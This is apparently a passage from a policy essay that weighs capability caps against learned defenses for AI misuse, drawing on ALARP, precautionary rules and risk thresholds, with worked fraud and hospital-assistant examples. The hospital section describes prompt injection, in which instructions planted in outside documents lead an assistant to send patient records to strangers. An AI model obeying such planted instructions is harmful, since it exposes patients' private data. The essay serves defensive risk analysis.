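The rule also adds up gains and losses as if the same people received both. Here, businesses gain from bulk messages while strangers lose their savings. With 60% displacement, a company following the rule would keep a function that is worth $2 million to its customers and costs other people $0.98 million. The victims never agreed to that exchange, and nobody will compensate them.

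One remedy is to give harm to outsiders more weight. In this case, any weight above about two makes the cap the better choice. The weight is a moral judgment, and a company that profits from the product shouldn't make it alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that every standard for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical view, though people rarely state it. Some standards protect particular groups more strictly. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

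### The British ALARP standard

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Safety specialists call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 judgment that defined the test. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Employers must therefore still take a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

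HSE has no formula for "gross", but its nuclear inspectors have rules of thumb. They start from a factor of two for low risks to the public, up to three for risks to workers, and ten for high risks to the public. With 60% displacement, removing bulk messages costs 2.04 times as much as the harm it prevents. The company could therefore refuse the cap by a narrow margin at a factor of two, but would have to impose it at three or ten. The factor has the same effect as a weight on harm to outsiders.

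ALARP normally covers only the hazards a company controls, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the UK government. A strict reading would therefore ignore displacement and credit the cap with the full $2.45 million. The review criticizes this narrow scope because reducing a risk in one place can increase it in another.

A more basic objection from economists is that ALARP can require safety measures that cost substantially more than they save, while ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops at the point where a measure costs as much as it saves (*ALARP—What does it really mean?*). The extra cost is easier to defend when the people at risk gain nothing from the activity than when they are its customers.

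The nuclear review's main complaint is that ALARP has become a ratchet. British regulators aim to keep the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site below 0.02 millisieverts, although the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 from all sources. They lowered their dose targets in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the danger had hardly changed. An AI company could make the same mistake by tightening its classifier whenever a new model allows it, without asking whether the remaining attacks do any harm. Users would then face more and more refusals for very little extra safety.

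The review proposes replacing gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate, which would also consider whether the measure prevents a desirable activity. In March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and hoped to finish by the end of the year. In late September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The US nuclear regulator has gone further and proposed dropping a similar principle while keeping its maximum doses, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026).

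These disputes are about radiation doses that are already very low. They don't show that ALARP would be too strict for AI agents, some of which still fail against a large share of adaptive attacks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") can ease the problem of infinite severity, because a developer may accept a risk once the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no effort is disproportionate if the harm is infinite, so someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide that its probability is low enough to accept.

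### Precaution

Precautionary rules are for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities. The best known is maximin, under which you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein repeats from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice.

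Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends this only when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about the gains they give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

Withholding detailed advice on making pathogens more infectious comes close to meeting these conditions. Removing a model's ability to find software flaws doesn't, because a hospital left with a serious software flaw also faces a terrible outcome. Sunstein's objections to maximin apply here, since eliminating one worst case can impose high costs, remove large benefits or create new risks of unknown size.

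An earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), proposed a milder rule for irreversible harm. Under this rule, regulators who don't know how likely or how large the harm is should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. The value of that option is the same as the value of waiting.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) shows that a strict precautionary rule can conflict with common sense. One version of the rule forbids an option that is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and permits either option if both are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two classifiers carry the same small risk of catastrophe, but one stops many more ordinary frauds. The rule permits either classifier, although the one that stops more fraud is plainly better.

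A supporter could drop the second part and use ordinary benefits to break ties. But Stewart also proves a conflict for a version without that part, and the results hold even when some probabilities can't be compared. These results are a good reason not to reduce precaution to a formula, but they don't refute Gardiner's more limited advice, which applies only when the gains at stake are small.

### A threshold on acceptable risk

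A third approach sets a maximum risk in advance. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the fraud example, the company might tolerate at most ten frauds a year. The cap would meet that limit because it allows one fraud a year, but the classifier would exceed it by allowing 50.

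A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also protects outsiders, because the company can't offset their losses with its customers' gains. But a simple threshold leaves out what users lose, so it would require the cap even if removing bulk messages cost honest businesses $50 million. It can also leave out displacement, unless it limits the increase in risk that the product causes, as would some thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss.

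They worry mainly that nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks of advanced AI. A company under pressure to meet a risk threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on limits on what a model can do, because tests can measure capabilities better than risks.

Many industries use two thresholds to avoid the harshness of a single one. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

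An AI developer could do something similar. Above an upper limit, it would impose a cap whatever the loss to users, or withdraw the product. Below a lower limit, a learned defense would be enough. Between the two limits, the developer would use the decision rule, with extra weight for harm to outsiders. This combination seems better than any of the rules alone, though someone with public authority would still have to set the upper limit when the possible harm is severe.

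### An ordered procedure

A developer can apply all this in six steps.

1. Name the harm and list the routes to it. "Misuse" is too vague to test, but "a fraudster sends the same false invoice to a thousand strangers" is specific enough. Koessler and colleagues call a map of the paths from causes to harm a risk model. They warn that a complete one is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so a developer should start with the few most important paths.

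2. Find the narrowest cap that covers those routes. The writing assistant could allow bulk messages only to people who have confirmed that they want them. Suppose this prevents 45 of the 50 frauds and costs businesses $0.3 million more than the classifier does. With 60% displacement, it still prevents $0.9 million of harm. The narrow cap is right in a case where removing the function was wrong.

3. Test both options against adaptive attacks, and give the attackers the same time and resources for each. For the cap, they should look for overlooked routes. Outside testers should do at least part of this work, because the developer may prefer one answer. For a complex harm such as a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate stages, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total.

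4. Estimate what users lose under each option, and check whether the same people bear most of the loss.

5. Check displacement by trying the same harmful tasks on other available systems.

6. Compare the options, vary the uncertain figures, and write down what evidence would lift the cap and when to review it.

For a minor harm, a developer can do this in an afternoon with rough figures. HSE likewise accepts a simple comparison of costs and benefits for many decisions and considers a more rigorous analysis useful for major ones. When a severe harm could happen before the tests are finished, the developer should impose the cap before completing the remaining steps.

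HSE also warns that a cost-benefit calculation can't be the only argument and can't justify abandoning established good practice. For example, a company shouldn't use the rule to justify giving an agent access to a payment system it doesn't need. Users lose nothing under least privilege in this case, so there is no loss to weigh against the risk.

### When to use both

A cap and a learned defense work well together when each covers something the other misses. If an email assistant can't send mail, for example, training can still make it less likely to give its user a false summary. A developer can also cap the few actions that could do great damage and leave the rest to a classifier.

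Adding a second safeguard isn't always worthwhile. The narrow cap on bulk messages leaves five frauds a year, which cost $250,000 in total. If the company also kept its old classifier, and that still cost businesses $300,000 in blocked messages, the classifier would do more harm than good even if it stopped all five frauds. A more lenient classifier might be worth adding. If it stopped four of the frauds and cost businesses $50,000, it would prevent $80,000 of harm, assuming 60% of the fraud it stopped moved elsewhere.

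When a catastrophe is possible, a developer should normally use both training and a capability cap. If each safeguard fails in 1% of attempts and the failures are independent, both fail in only 1 of 10,000 attempts on average. The failures are not independent if a trained model decides when the cap applies.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to read referral letters and other outside documents, look up patient records and write replies. The main risk is that instructions planted in a document could make it send a patient's record to a stranger. Under Meta's Rule of Two, this assistant could not send anything on its own.

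Data can leave through routes such as email, web requests, links, images and messages to other agents. The narrowest restriction that covers these routes lets the assistant draft replies in plain text but leaves sending them to the staff. The assistant doesn't need general web access. It can still search records and summarize letters, which is probably most of its value.

The following figures are invented. The hospital receives 400 hostile documents a year, and each leak does $300,000 of harm. In adaptive tests, attacks succeed 0.5% of the time with a learned defense and 0.01% with the cap, so the cap prevents about $588,000 more harm a year. Staff send 200 letters a day, and the cap adds 20 seconds to each, or about 406 hours a year, costing $41,000 at $100 an hour. Displacement is low because a thief who wants these records has to get them from this hospital. The cap is clearly right,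 even before adding the extra weight that patients who never chose the assistant deserve.

The cap on sending does not protect against a planted document that contains a false allergy or the wrong dose. The hospital should also prevent the assistant from changing prescriptions, train it to resist planted instructions, and have it show clinicians the original passage beside each summary.

Several facts could reverse the decision on sending:

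- Skilled attackers succeed less than about 0.044% of the time against the learned defense. The yearly benefit of the cap would then be smaller than the value of the staff's time. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 7,000 varied attacks without a success. This could be its condition for lifting the cap, though the extra weight for patients would justify a stricter one.
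- The hospital accepts documents only from verified senders and receives fewer than about 28 hostile ones a year.
- Staff find the assistant so inconvenient that they paste records into unapproved chatbots. At these figures, about 93% of the prevented harm would have to return this way before the cap became the wrong choice.
- Waiting for staff to send urgent results costs lives. One additional death every ten years, valued at $10 million, would add $1 million a year to the cost of the cap.

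Even in the last case, the hospital could have ordinary software send urgent results straight from the laboratory's system to doctors in a fixed directory, without letting the assistant choose the text or the recipient. The cap on the assistant could then stay in place for everything else.
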